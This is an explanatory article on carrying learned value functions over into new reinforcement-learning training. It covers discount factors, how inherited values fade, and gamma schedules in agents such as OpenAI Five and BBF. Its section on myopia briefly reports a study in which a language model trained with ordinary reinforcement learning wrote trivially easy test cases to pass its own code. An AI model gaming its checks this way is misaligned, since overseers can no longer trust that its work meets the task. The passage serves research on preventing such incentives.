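# Reusing value functions from earlier training in reinforcement learning agents

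## What a value function stores and what can be carried over

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that plays a game or steers a robot, learns from rewards which actions to choose. Many of its algorithms learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or from an action taken in it. An agent can use this estimate to pass up a small reward now for a larger one later, without first working through every possible future.

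Good value estimates can take a lot of time and money to learn. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a human-like level, trained for ten months. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) estimates that repeating the training of AlphaStar, a StarCraft agent, would cost several million dollars. Engineers who change the network, the reward or the data therefore often keep what the old agent learned and continue training from there. Whether the old estimates help depends on what they represent and how the algorithm updates them.

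### Rewards, delay and the discount factor

At each step, the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a. The environment then returns a reward r, a single number, and moves to a next state s′. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each action in every state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state.

The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by the discount factor γ (gamma) once for every step of delay:

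r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for using it. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also gives more weight to early rewards, which favors shorter routes. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. The expected length of the interaction is then roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, called the effective horizon. It is 2 steps at γ = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. A controller that acts every tenth of a second with γ = 0.95 has an effective horizon of about two seconds.

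Discounting reduces a reward's weight gradually, so the horizon is not a sharp cutoff. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away still counts for about a third of its undiscounted value, and a large enough reward can affect the value estimate from well beyond the horizon.

### Take or wait

In a simple example, an agent in state s0 can choose between two actions. "Take" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. "Wait" gives a reward of 0 and leads to s1. The only action in s1 gives a reward of 0 and leads to s2, where the only action gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

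A value function comes in two forms. V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait two steps for a reward of 10, and the episode ends after either reward. With discount factor γ, Q(take) is 1 and Q(wait) is 10γ².

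| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | V(s2) | V(s1) | Q(wait) | Q(take) | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | take |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | take |
| 0.316 | 1.46 | 10 | 3.16 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | wait |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 1 | wait |

The preference switches where 10γ² = 1, at a γ of about 0.316. The effective horizon at that γ is about 1.5 steps, which is shorter than the delay, but the delayed reward is large enough to compensate. V(s2) is 10 in every row because the next move from s2 earns the reward, so no discount applies. Changing the discount factor therefore leaves some stored values exactly right and makes others badly wrong.

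The value of s0 also depends on the policy. At γ = 0.9, it is 8.1 for an agent that always waits, 1 for one that always takes, and 4.55 for one that tosses a coin. Every value function is defined for a particular policy, and the optimal value function is the one for the best policy.

A larger γ does not always favour the longer route. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) work through two forks much like this one. In the first, the left branch gives an immediate reward of 10 and the right branch leads to a distant reward worth 200γ⁴ at the fork. They say the better choice changes from left to right at γ = 0.5, though by that formula it changes near 0.47. In the second, the right branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in turn. Its value is 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds an immediate 10 only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent with a very short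 horizon goes left because it discounts the gain heavily, as does one with a very long horizon, because the later loss cancels most of the gain. Setting γ = 1 can cause a different problem. In a small grid world that Murphy describes, every action then has the same value because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the value function does not favour reaching it sooner.

### How the numbers get there

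All these values obey one recursive rule, the Bellman equation. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of whatever comes next. For the best policy it reads

Q(s, a) = average of ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) )

where the average runs over the possible next states and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. For any other policy, the average over that policy's own choices replaces the maximum. In the take-or-wait task at γ = 0.9 the equation gives V(s1) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and then Q(wait) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

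An agent that has a full model of its environment can solve these equations directly. Most agents have only samples: in this state, this action brought this reward and that next state. Q-learning, the standard algorithm for this situation, nudges the estimate after every sample:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The learning rate η sets how far each update moves the current estimate towards the target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). The gap between the target and the current estimate is the temporal-difference error. The target contains another of the agent's own estimates, and updating one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping. Monte Carlo estimation instead uses the actual return, so the agent learns nothing until the episode ends. This removes the dependence on other estimates, but returns vary a great deal from one episode to the next. An n-step target combines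 the two approaches by adding up n real rewards and estimating the rest with a stored value multiplied by γⁿ.

Bootstrapping moves value backwards one state at a time. If every estimate starts at 0, γ is 0.9 and η is 1, each update sets the estimate equal to its target. The first time the agent waits, only V(s2) changes, rising to 10. On the second pass, V(s1) becomes 9, and Q(wait) rises to 8.1 only on the third. Value spreads just as slowly in Murphy's grid world, where 1, 0.9 and 0.81 appear in successive episodes, each farther from the goal.

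If the agent starts with the old V(s1) = 9, one visit to "wait" is enough to set Q(wait) to 8.1. This speed makes reuse attractive but also risky, because a wrong V(s1) would reach Q(wait) just as quickly.

### The parts of a modern agent

A table with one entry per state works for three states, but for images or robot joints, engineers use a neural network. Its weights determine all the values, so an update made for one state also shifts the estimates for others. Many agents have both a critic, which holds the value function, and an actor, which chooses the actions. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the actor learns from the critic's temporal-difference error. Other agents have no separate actor and pick the action with the highest Q, except when they occasionally take a random action to explore.

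A replay buffer stores past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The agent trains on random batches drawn from the buffer, which lets it use each transition many times and keeps successive training samples from being too similar.

A target network is a delayed copy of the critic that supplies the bootstrapped part of the target. Algorithms use one because a network trained towards its own output can diverge. According to Murphy, this can happen when training combines function approximation, such as a neural network, with bootstrapping and data from a policy other than the one being trained. The algorithm either refreshes the copy periodically or updates it as a slow moving average of the critic's weights.

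Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed dataset, such as logs from an earlier controller, so the agent cannot test actions missing from the data while it learns. Engineers often follow this with a phase of live interaction, a sequence called offline-to-online training.

### What a new agent can inherit

Agarwal and colleagues use the phrase "reincarnating reinforcement learning" for building new agents out of the remains of old ones, and they count learned weights, policies and logged data among those remains. As far as value functions are concerned, the possible inheritance is this:

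- The critic's weights, as a warm start. The new agent begins with the old value function and goes on updating it, so the old values fade at a pace that depends on the new training.
- The critic as a frozen critic. New training consults the old value function, for instance to score the state in which a short horizon ends, and never updates it.
- The actor. The new agent keeps the old way of acting and learns its values afresh. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) concerns this case: a policy that has learned from a large dataset by supervised imitation, with no offline reinforcement learning and hence no critic to hand on.
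- Stored experience. The old replay buffer or dataset goes into the new agent's training, and the new critic works out its own values from it.

Engineers freely combine critics, actors and data from earlier training. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with an old critic, an old actor and the offline dataset. It keeps the old critic and actor fixed for a while as it trains a second critic.

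The items differ in how much information they preserve about the old agent's training. A stored value doesn't reveal the reward or discount factor that produced it. A value of 9 for s1 fits a reward of 10 one step away at γ = 0.9, but it also fits a reward of 18 at γ = 0.5, or 9 with no discounting. Stored experience preserves the individual rewards and transitions. Three transitions (wait for 0, move on for 0, leave for 10) are enough to compute Q(wait) for any γ, even one chosen after the old agent collected them. An actor preserves the least. It may preserve the fact that the old agent waited in s0, but not whether waiting was worth 8.1 or barely more than 1.

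### What may differ between old and new training

The new data determine which old values further training can correct. Their coverage is the set of states and actions they contain. If every new episode in the take-or-wait task ends with "take", the data contain no information about s1 or s2. Coverage can change unintentionally, because an agent that collects its own data stops visiting states that its policy avoids.

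Changing the reward changes the correct values. If the reward for leaving s2 falls from 10 to 1, then at γ = 0.9 waiting is worth 0.81, less than the 1 for taking. An inherited critic still values waiting at 8.1.

Changing the discount factor has a similar effect, even when the task stays the same. When γ falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the correct V(s1) drops from 9 to 2 and Q(wait) from 8.1 to 0.4, while V(s2) does not change. Samiei and colleagues let an agent forage for 40 rewards scattered around two points on a grid. A γ of 0.938 (an effective horizon of about 16 steps) worked best when the rewards lay close together, and 0.969 (about 32 steps) worked best when they lay further apart. An engineer who moves an agent between two such tasks therefore has good reason to change its discount factor too.

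Whether the old weights can be carried over depends on the new network's architecture. The OpenAI Five team repeatedly enlarged its network during development and converted the trained weights to the larger shape, a process it called "surgery". Agarwal and colleagues point out that such conversions do not extend to arbitrary new designs, such as a recurrent network in place of a feed-forward one, and cannot turn a policy into a value function. When the weights cannot be converted, the new agent has to learn from the old one's behaviour or from its data.

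### Myopic objectives and myopic behaviour

At γ = 0 the return is just the next reward. A training objective that counts only immediate rewards is called myopic, and the word is sometimes used more loosely for objectives that count only near rewards, as with γ = 0.2. An agent behaves myopically if it chooses as though only immediate or near rewards mattered, whatever objective it trained on. Writers on AI safety have used "myopia" for both the objective and the behaviour, and for other properties too. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls an agent with a discount factor of zero "time-limited myopic" and treats it as one member of a wider class. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes several properties that share the name.

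An agent can have a far-sighted objective and still behave short-sightedly, or the reverse. For example, an agent with γ = 0.9, all estimates at 0 and no exploration may happen to try "take" first. Q(take) then becomes 1, Q(wait) stays at 0, and the agent takes the reward of 1 in every later episode. It behaves short-sightedly because it never finds the reward of 10.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case, a training method that optimises each action for its immediate reward only, but adds to that reward an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will prove later. If an overseer grants 5 for waiting in s0, an agent with γ = 0 compares 5 with 1 and waits, because the reward already reflects the overseer's foresight. The paper adds that policies can work over longer stretches even without such help, much as language models trained to predict the next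 token produce coherent paragraphs. The objective still makes a difference. In one of the paper's tests, a language model first wrote test cases and then code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write trivially easy test cases, and the myopic method avoided this. The paper claims only that the method removes the incentive for multi-step schemes, and does not guarantee that the resulting policy contains none.

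*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides more direct evidence. In its experiment, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, so defecting earns more reward in the present round and cooperating earns more in later ones. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, but agents trained with Q-learning or population-based training sometimes cooperated. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This favours learners whose earlier cooperation has raised their current score, and the discount factor inside each learner does not control that selection. The experiment shows that an agent's behaviour can differ from what its objective implies, but it did not reuse values from an earlier far-sighted training run, so it does not show how often such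 reuse would cause this.

An agent that inherits what it learned earlier can, at least briefly, behave in a way that doesn't match its current discount factor, γ. If an engineer takes an agent that has learned to wait for a later reward and sets γ to 0, the agent still waits in the next episode because no update has yet changed its actor or critic.

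## How fast old values fade when training continues

The mismatch lasts until updates have replaced the inherited values. The number of updates this takes can be calculated exactly when the agent keeps its values in a table, training updates every entry, the environment does not change and the discount factor γ is below 1. The speed depends on the new discount factor, not the old one. The shorter the new horizon, the faster the inherited values fade.

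### Full sweeps

Policy evaluation is the easiest case, because the agent keeps its policy fixed and only learns what that policy is worth. One sweep updates every entry once and sets it equal to its exact target, using the values that stood in the table before the sweep. Let Q₀ be the inherited table, r the expected immediate rewards, and P the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state-action pair to each possible next pair. The first sweep gives r + γPQ₀, the second gives r + γPr + (γP)²Q₀, and after k sweeps the table is

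Qₖ = r + γPr + … + (γP)ᵏ⁻¹r + (γP)ᵏQ₀.

Only the last term contains the old values. Multiplying by Pᵏ replaces each entry with the mean old value of the pairs that the agent might reach k steps later. If episodes never end, the weights in that mean add up to 1, so the old values have a total weight of γᵏ. If episodes can end, the weights add up to less and the old values fade faster.

| New γ | Weight of old values after 10 sweeps | After 50 sweeps | Sweeps until the weight is below 1% |
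|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.605 | 459 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.005 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Q-learning is harder to analyse because the old values also influence which next action supplies the maximum, so they no longer form a separate term. A bound of the same form still holds. Suppose two tables differ by at most d in any entry. Their maxima in any state also differ by at most d, and averaging cannot increase the difference, so after one full sweep the tables differ by at most γd. A sweep leaves the optimal table unchanged, so k sweeps reduce the largest error in any other table to at most γᵏ times its initial size. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that reaching an accuracy of ε takes at most 1/(1 − γ) · log(initial error/ε) sweeps, regardless of the number of states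 and actions.

*DisCor* (2020), which estimates the errors in a Q-function during training, reports that the starting values mattered for about 59 of the 300 or 500 iterations in its grid-world experiments, where γ = 0.95. At that γ, 59 sweeps are just enough to shrink an error of 20 to below 1.

Under the same bound, halving the initial error saves log 2/log(1/γ) sweeps, which is 69 at γ = 0.99, 6.6 at 0.9 and 1 at 0.5. At γ = 0 it saves nothing, since one sweep removes any error. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares starting points in a similar way for fitted Q-iteration, a method that repeatedly fits a function to Bellman targets computed from a dataset. It assumes that every fit adds an error of the same size, whatever the starting values were. The paper calls this a strong assumption, and for neural networks it probably is.

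### Small steps

An agent that learns from samples moves each entry only part of the way to its target. The effect is easiest to see in a self-loop, a single state whose only action leads back to it. If the current value has an error e, an update with learning rate η leaves an error of

(1 − η)e + ηγe = (1 − η(1 − γ))e.

The update leaves (1 − η)e of the error in place and adds back ηγe through the target, which contains the same wrong value. At η = 0.1, the error halves every 693 updates for γ = 0.99, every 69 for γ = 0.9 and every 6.6 for γ = 0.

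Most of the delay at long horizons occurs because each update's target adds back some of the old error. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Partial Dynamics Knowledge* (2023) describes the product (1 − η₁)(1 − η₂)…(1 − ηₜ) as the weight of an initial Q-value in the estimate after t updates. At η = 0.1, this weight falls to 0.005 after 50 updates, but 95% of the old error remains in the self-loop at γ = 0.99.

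*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) proves that the factor 1 − η(1 − γ) is also the worst-case rate for a whole table. The proof assumes that each update covers all entries and uses exact expectations. Most agents, however, update one entry at a time, from a sampled transition. For that case, *Switching Theory for Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) bounds the rate by 1 − ηd(1 − γ), where d is the probability of sampling the rarest state-action pair. With 100 equally likely pairs, η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this gives a half-life of about 69,300 updates, or 693 per entry, though old values can fade faster. The bound requires d to be above zero, and a pair that never appears in the new data can keep its old value indefinitely. A constant learning rate also leaves a random error of order √η after the old values have faded.

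Smaller learning rates reduce this noise but make the old values fade more slowly. According to Chen and colleagues, Q-learning on sampled transitions can reach accuracy ε with a constant learning rate of order (1 − γ)³ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. At that rate, the number of updates per entry required for old errors to fade grows as 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), so doubling the effective horizon multiplies the required updates by about sixteen.

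Learning rates that shrink over time can almost stop the fading. Each update multiplies the old error in the self-loop by 1 − η(1 − γ), so with η = 1/n at the nth update, the error shrinks roughly as n^−(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, 87% of it remains after a million updates. *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (2020) identifies this step size as a reason Q-learning can be extremely slow when γ is close to 1, and studies the larger step 1/((1 − γ)n) as an alternative. In the self-loop, that step makes the factor 1 − 1/n for every γ.

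*Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* (2026) analyses a compromise in which the learning rate falls linearly to zero over a preset number of steps. The large early steps quickly erase the starting values, and the small late steps remove the noise.

### Slow target networks

A target network delays the fading further because it keeps supplying old values after the critic has begun to change. Suppose the algorithm copies the critic into the target network every m updates. Between two copies, the target contains the same error e throughout. The critic's own error moves from e towards γe, and after m updates it is

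[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)ᵐ] e.

Lee shows that the factor in brackets is the worst-case rate per period for a whole table. If m is large, the factor is close to γ, so the entire period achieves no more than one full sweep would. The half-lives below are in updates, at η = 0.1.

| New γ | No target network | Copy every 100 updates | Copy every 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 693 | 6,900 | 69,000 |
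| 0.9 | 69 | 660 | 6,600 |
| 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The last row does not change because the target network has no effect at γ = 0, where the learning target is just the reward. Algorithms that update the target network as a moving average of the critic behave much like those that periodically copy the critic into it. If each update moves the target network 0.5% of the way towards the critic, the old error in the self-loop at γ = 0.99 halves about every 14,500 updates.

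A long period has an advantage too, since it averages out more of the noise in each sweep. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, compared different periods in a grid world and in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. With short periods, learning sometimes failed entirely. With medium ones it was fast but then levelled off, and with long ones it was slow but successful. They recommend starting with short periods and lengthening them geometrically, because rough sweeps are good enough while the error is large. This advice suits an agent that inherits badly wrong values. If the inherited values are already nearly right, the same reasoning favours long periods from the start.

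When an agent stores its values in a table, a target network can only slow the fading. When it instead computes them from a limited set of features, updating one value disturbs others, and Q-learning may fail to converge. Lee proves that if full sweeps followed by a refit reliably shrink the error, then training with a long enough target period and a small enough learning rate does too, even where Q-learning without a target network has no such guarantee. In those cases the slow target may be what allows the old errors to disappear. The half-lives listed in the table do not apply to such agents or to neural networks, although the dependence on γ and the target period is still a useful guide.

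### The take-or-wait agent with a shorter horizon

Suppose an engineer lowers γ from 0.9 to 0.2 for an agent that has already learned the take-or-wait task. With η = 1, full sweeps change its table as follows:

| | V(s2) | V(s1) | Q(wait) | Q(take) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 1 | wait |
| After sweep 1 | 10 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 | wait |
| After sweep 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | take |

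The first sweep multiplies the new discount factor by the old V(s1), giving 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, so the agent still waits even though the sweep has updated every entry under the short-horizon objective. The second sweep uses the corrected V(s1) and gives the right value, 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A single sweep would be enough if the agent updated s1 before s0 and used the new value immediately.

The old values are gone after two sweeps, which is faster than the general rate γᵏ implies. This is because every episode ends within three steps, so P³ is zero. Three sweeps would remove any inherited values from this task, even at γ = 0.99.

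At γ = 0, a single sweep with η = 1 sets Q(wait) to its immediate reward of 0. With η = 0.1, each update of "wait" only multiplies the value by 0.9. Q(wait) is 1.09 after 19 updates and falls below the value of taking on the 20th, when it reaches 0.98. At γ = 0.2 and the same learning rate, falling below the value of taking requires 29 full sweeps, because the target includes V(s1), which also falls gradually.

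An agent that always picks the action with the higher estimated value would generate the 20 updates itself, since it keeps waiting until its estimate for "wait" falls below its estimate for "take". After the 20th update, it switches to "take" and stops collecting data about "wait". Its behaviour is then right for the new objective, but its estimate for "wait" stays at 0.98 even though the correct value is 0.

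### The exact gap between two discount factors

If the policy stays the same, a formula gives the new values directly from the old ones. It assumes that rewards and transitions have not changed and that V_old is exact for the old discount factor. P now stands for the probabilities of moving between states under the policy. The two value functions satisfy

V_old = r + γ_old P V_old and V_new = r + γ_new P V_new.

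Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the rewards. Collecting the terms in V_new − V_old then gives

V_new = V_old + (γ_new − γ_old)(I − γ_new P)⁻¹ P V_old,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by (I − γ_new P)⁻¹ adds up a stream of future rewards, discounted at γ_new. The correction is therefore a value function in its own right, in which the "reward" at each step is the old value of the next state times the change in γ.

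For the agent that always waits, the two states after s0 have old values of 9 and 10. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.2 changes it by −0.7, so the correction at s0 is −0.7 × (9 + 0.2 × 10) = −7.7. Adding this to the old value of 8.1 gives 0.4, the correct value of waiting. The best policy at γ = 0.2 takes the reward of 1 instead, but the formula cannot find that policy because it keeps P fixed.

The formula also implies that the largest error in an inherited table at the start of new training is at most |γ_new − γ_old|/(1 − γ_new) times the largest old value. A task that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever reaches this limit. Its value is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.9, so a change in either direction starts with an error of 90. The error falls below 1 after 43 full sweeps if γ is lowered to 0.9, and after 448 if γ is raised to 0.99.

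Starting from zeros would take 22 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. In this task, the old table is therefore worse than one filled with zeros when the horizon shrinks and barely better when it grows. Reuse would help more in most tasks, because an inherited table usually contains useful differences between actions, whereas the entries in this one are all the same and don't affect which action looks best.

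### Storing the gaps separately

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, built a learning method on the same relationship. Their method, TD(Δ), uses a series of increasing discount factors γ₀, γ₁, … and learns the value function for the smallest one in the ordinary way. For each larger one it learns only the difference from the one before, W_z = V_γz − V_γz−1. Each difference obeys its own Bellman-type equation:

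W_z(s) = average of ( (γ_z − γ_z−1) V_γz−1(s′) + γ_z W_z(s′) ).

Adding the pieces gives the value at the largest discount factor. With discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, the waiting agent would store 0.4 and 7.7 for s0, which add up to 8.1. If an engineer then lowered γ to 0.2, the agent could drop the 7.7 and keep 0.4, the right value for its current policy, without waiting for the old value to fade. This works only for discount factors in the series, which by default doubles the effective horizon at each step.

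The paper presents access to shorter horizons as a side benefit. The main aim is faster learning, since the short-horizon pieces can settle first and then support the longer ones. The paper reports gains on Atari games with frequent rewards. It also proves that TD(Δ) with linear features makes exactly the same estimates as ordinary temporal-difference learning under three conditions: the pieces initially add up to the ordinary learner's starting estimate, they share one learning rate, and their settings for multi-step targets match. So any advantage has to come from treating the pieces differently, not from the split alone.

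*Composite Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and Boedecker, 2019) extends TD(Δ) to data from other policies. It also proposes a different split, in which one set of functions estimates the rewards of the next n steps and another estimates everything after that. The estimate for one step ahead learns only from the immediate reward, the estimate for two steps bootstraps from it, and so on up to n. With full sweeps and η = 1, the starting values of these short-range functions would therefore disappear after n sweeps, even at γ = 0.99. Old values could still influence them indirectly, because the full Q-function determines which next action they evaluate.

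Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, start from a version of the formula with the two discount factors swapped:

V_new = V_old + (γ_new − γ_old)(I − γ_old P)⁻¹ P V_new.

The unknown V_new appears on both sides of the equation, but repeatedly substituting the right-hand side into itself produces a series that uses only V_old. When γ rises, each further term multiplies the paper's bound on the remaining error by (γ_new − γ_old)/(1 − γ_old), which is 0.9 for a change from 0.9 to 0.99. In a test on a random task with ten states, γ was raised from 0.2 to 0.8. With exact calculations, the error fell exponentially as terms were added. With sampled data, it fell at first and later rose slightly, because each term also adds noise.

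The convergence proof covers only increases in γ, and a large decrease can make the series useless. In a self-loop, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.2 makes each term seven times as large as the one before, with alternating signs. In the take-or-wait task, the series stops because the episode ends, but its estimates for s0 go from 8.1 to −4.5 before reaching 0.4.

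## What happens when the discount factor is changed during training

Researchers often change γ partway through training while keeping the network, and most published schedules raise it. Values converge in fewer sweeps when γ is low, so an agent can first estimate near-term rewards and then use those estimates to learn about later ones. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, trace this approach to Prokhorov and Wunsch (1997), who advised starting at γ = 0 and raising it repeatedly once learning has had some success.

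### Raising γ in an Atari agent

François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with DQN, a Q-learning agent that plays Atari games from screen images. They kept the same network throughout and changed γ after every 250,000 steps by the rule

γ_next = 1 − 0.98(1 − γ).

Each change lengthens the effective horizon by about 2%. Since γ reached 0.99 after 20 million steps, or 80 changes, it must have started near 0.95, so the horizon grew from about 20 steps to 100. The comparison agent used 0.99 from the start. The scores below are averages over five runs at 20 million steps.

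| Game | γ fixed at 0.99 | γ rising to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-bert | 7,960 | 13,031 |
| Seaquest | 4,072 | 6,095 |
| Enduro | 846 | 996 |
| Beam Rider | 8,699 | 9,741 |
| Breakout | 363 | 356 |

The Q-bert result is the most convincing, because the worst run with a rising γ scored 12,828, while the best run with a fixed γ scored 8,262. The Seaquest average is misleading, because raising γ did harm in three of the five runs. Those three scored 2,570, 2,575 and 2,583, less than any of the five runs with a fixed γ, while the other two scored above 11,000.

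François-Lavet and colleagues suggest that a low discount factor (γ) reduces exploration, so the agent can settle into a local optimum, a way of playing that no small change improves, and never discover parts of the game. Raising γ later does not necessarily help, because a higher γ gives more weight to distant rewards only if the agent's data contain them. In one stalled Seaquest run, the agent escaped the local optimum after a simple rule made it take more random actions.

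Much of the schedule's benefit was faster learning. By 50 million steps, its lead in Q-bert had shrunk to 13,997 against 12,958, and the schedule was slightly behind in Seaquest, Breakout and a sixth game, Space Invaders. These later figures may come from single runs, because the two Enduro scores, 817 and 929, are identical to those of the first run of each kind at 20 million steps. The best results in all six games came from combining the rising γ with a learning rate that started at twice the usual value and fell by 2% each time γ changed. This combination reached 16,124 in Seaquest.

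### Overestimation at long horizons

In another test, γ kept increasing past 0.99. Scores in Q-bert and Seaquest then fell sharply, and the average value estimate rose far too high.

Q-learning tends to overestimate values because its target uses the highest of several imperfect estimates, which is often too high. Bootstrapping then passes the excess on to earlier states. If every target is too high by b, the errors add up to b + γb + γ²b + …, or b/(1 − γ). That is 20b at γ = 0.95, 100b at 0.99 and 1,000b at 0.999. A bias that does little harm at the start of a schedule that raises γ can therefore obscure the real differences between actions by the end. Starting from good values learned at one γ does not prevent this, because the excess builds up again under the new γ.

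Chau (2021), in *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping*, found the same problem with a simulated robot that sorts objects into bins. At very high discount factors, the Q-values diverged unless training used Double Q-learning, in which one network picks the best next action and another supplies its value. Scheduling the discount factor made no visible difference to performance, possibly because a schedule helps mainly by limiting overestimation, which Double Q-learning already does.

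### OpenAI Five and BBF

The horizon of the Dota 2 agent OpenAI Five changed much more. In a blog post on an early version, OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during a single training run. The time it takes a reward to lose half its weight therefore grew from 46 seconds to five minutes.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the later ten-month run, in which the effective horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds of game time. The agent acts every 0.133 seconds, so the horizon grew from about 450 steps to 6,300. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the corresponding final discount factor as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.999841.

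The ten-month run doesn't isolate the effect of the longer horizon, because the team was also changing the game version, the network and other settings. Better evidence comes from a separate experiment in which Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and resumed its training with different horizons, including 180 seconds as a control. Longer horizons raised the agent's win rate against its earlier self, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains tailed off. A value function trained with one horizon can therefore be adapted to a longer one without restarting training.

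The team later trained a second agent from scratch, called Rerun, and raised its horizon only from 180 seconds to 360. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, and the team concluded that the last extension of OpenAI Five's horizon, from 360 to 840 seconds, had not been important.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduces BBF, an Atari agent designed to learn from about two hours of play, which repeats a schedule of rising γ many times during training. Every 40,000 updates, BBF resets its network's final layers to new random weights and moves its image-processing layers halfway towards random values. Over the next 10,000 updates, γ rises from 0.97 to 0.997, and the number of real rewards in each target falls from 10 to 3. Both schedules beat fixed settings in the paper's tests. BBF is based on Rainbow, which already includes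 Double Q-learning to reduce overestimation, so the benefit of raising γ counts against the idea that schedules only limit overestimation.

The two schedules together help the network recover from each reset, because the early targets quickly reduce the influence of the random starting values and the later ones extend the horizon. A target with n real rewards multiplies the stored value by γⁿ, which is 0.74 just after a reset and 0.99 at the end of the schedule. In the sweep calculation for tables, the random starting values would fall below 1% of their original weight after 16 sweeps at the first setting and 511 at the last.

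### The change of scale

Changing γ also changes the size of the values the critic must predict. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 2 at γ = 0.5.

If γ drops from 0.99 to 0.5, the first target in this task is 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51, so the temporal-difference error is −49. If γ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the first target is 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98, so the error is 0.98. The stored value is initially off by 98 in both cases, but the network makes a few large corrections when γ is lowered and many small ones when it is raised.

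While the agent is adjusting to a new discount factor γ, some of its values are on the old scale and others are on the new one, but it compares them as if they were all on the same scale. Suppose it can enter one of two corridors, where the first gives a reward of 1 at every step and the second gives 2. The second is better at any γ. The corridors' values are 100 and 200 at γ = 0.99, and 2 and 4 at γ = 0.5. If γ is lowered from 0.99 to 0.5 and only the second corridor's value has been updated, the agent compares 100 with 4 and prefers the worse corridor.

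- If γ has dropped to 0.5 and training has corrected only the second corridor, the agent compares 100 with 4 and enters the first.
- If γ has risen to 0.99 and training has corrected only the first corridor, the agent compares 100 with 4 and again enters the first.

After the discount factor drops, the agent prefers the corridor with the outdated value, and its visits there provide the data to correct it. After a rise, the agent prefers the corridor whose value has already been corrected, so it may never collect the data needed to learn that the other is better. If the rewards are negative, the two cases swap. Raising the discount factor during training therefore requires continued exploration, and too little of it may have contributed to the problems in Seaquest.

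In a neural network, the value estimates for different states share weights, so they do not move to the new scale independently. Dividing all outputs by 50 would not work either, because some values, such as V(s2) in the take-or-wait task, do not depend on γ. Multiplying every value by 1 − γ would give a constant reward the same value of 1 at any horizon, but the scaled V(s2) would rise from 1 to 8 when γ falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

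Large errors may also damage the actor when it shares layers with the critic, as it does in OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues saw a similar danger in enlarging the network, because new weights with random values could cause gradients large enough to destroy learned behaviour. They don't report such damage from changing γ, but in Rerun they spread each change of horizon over one or two days.

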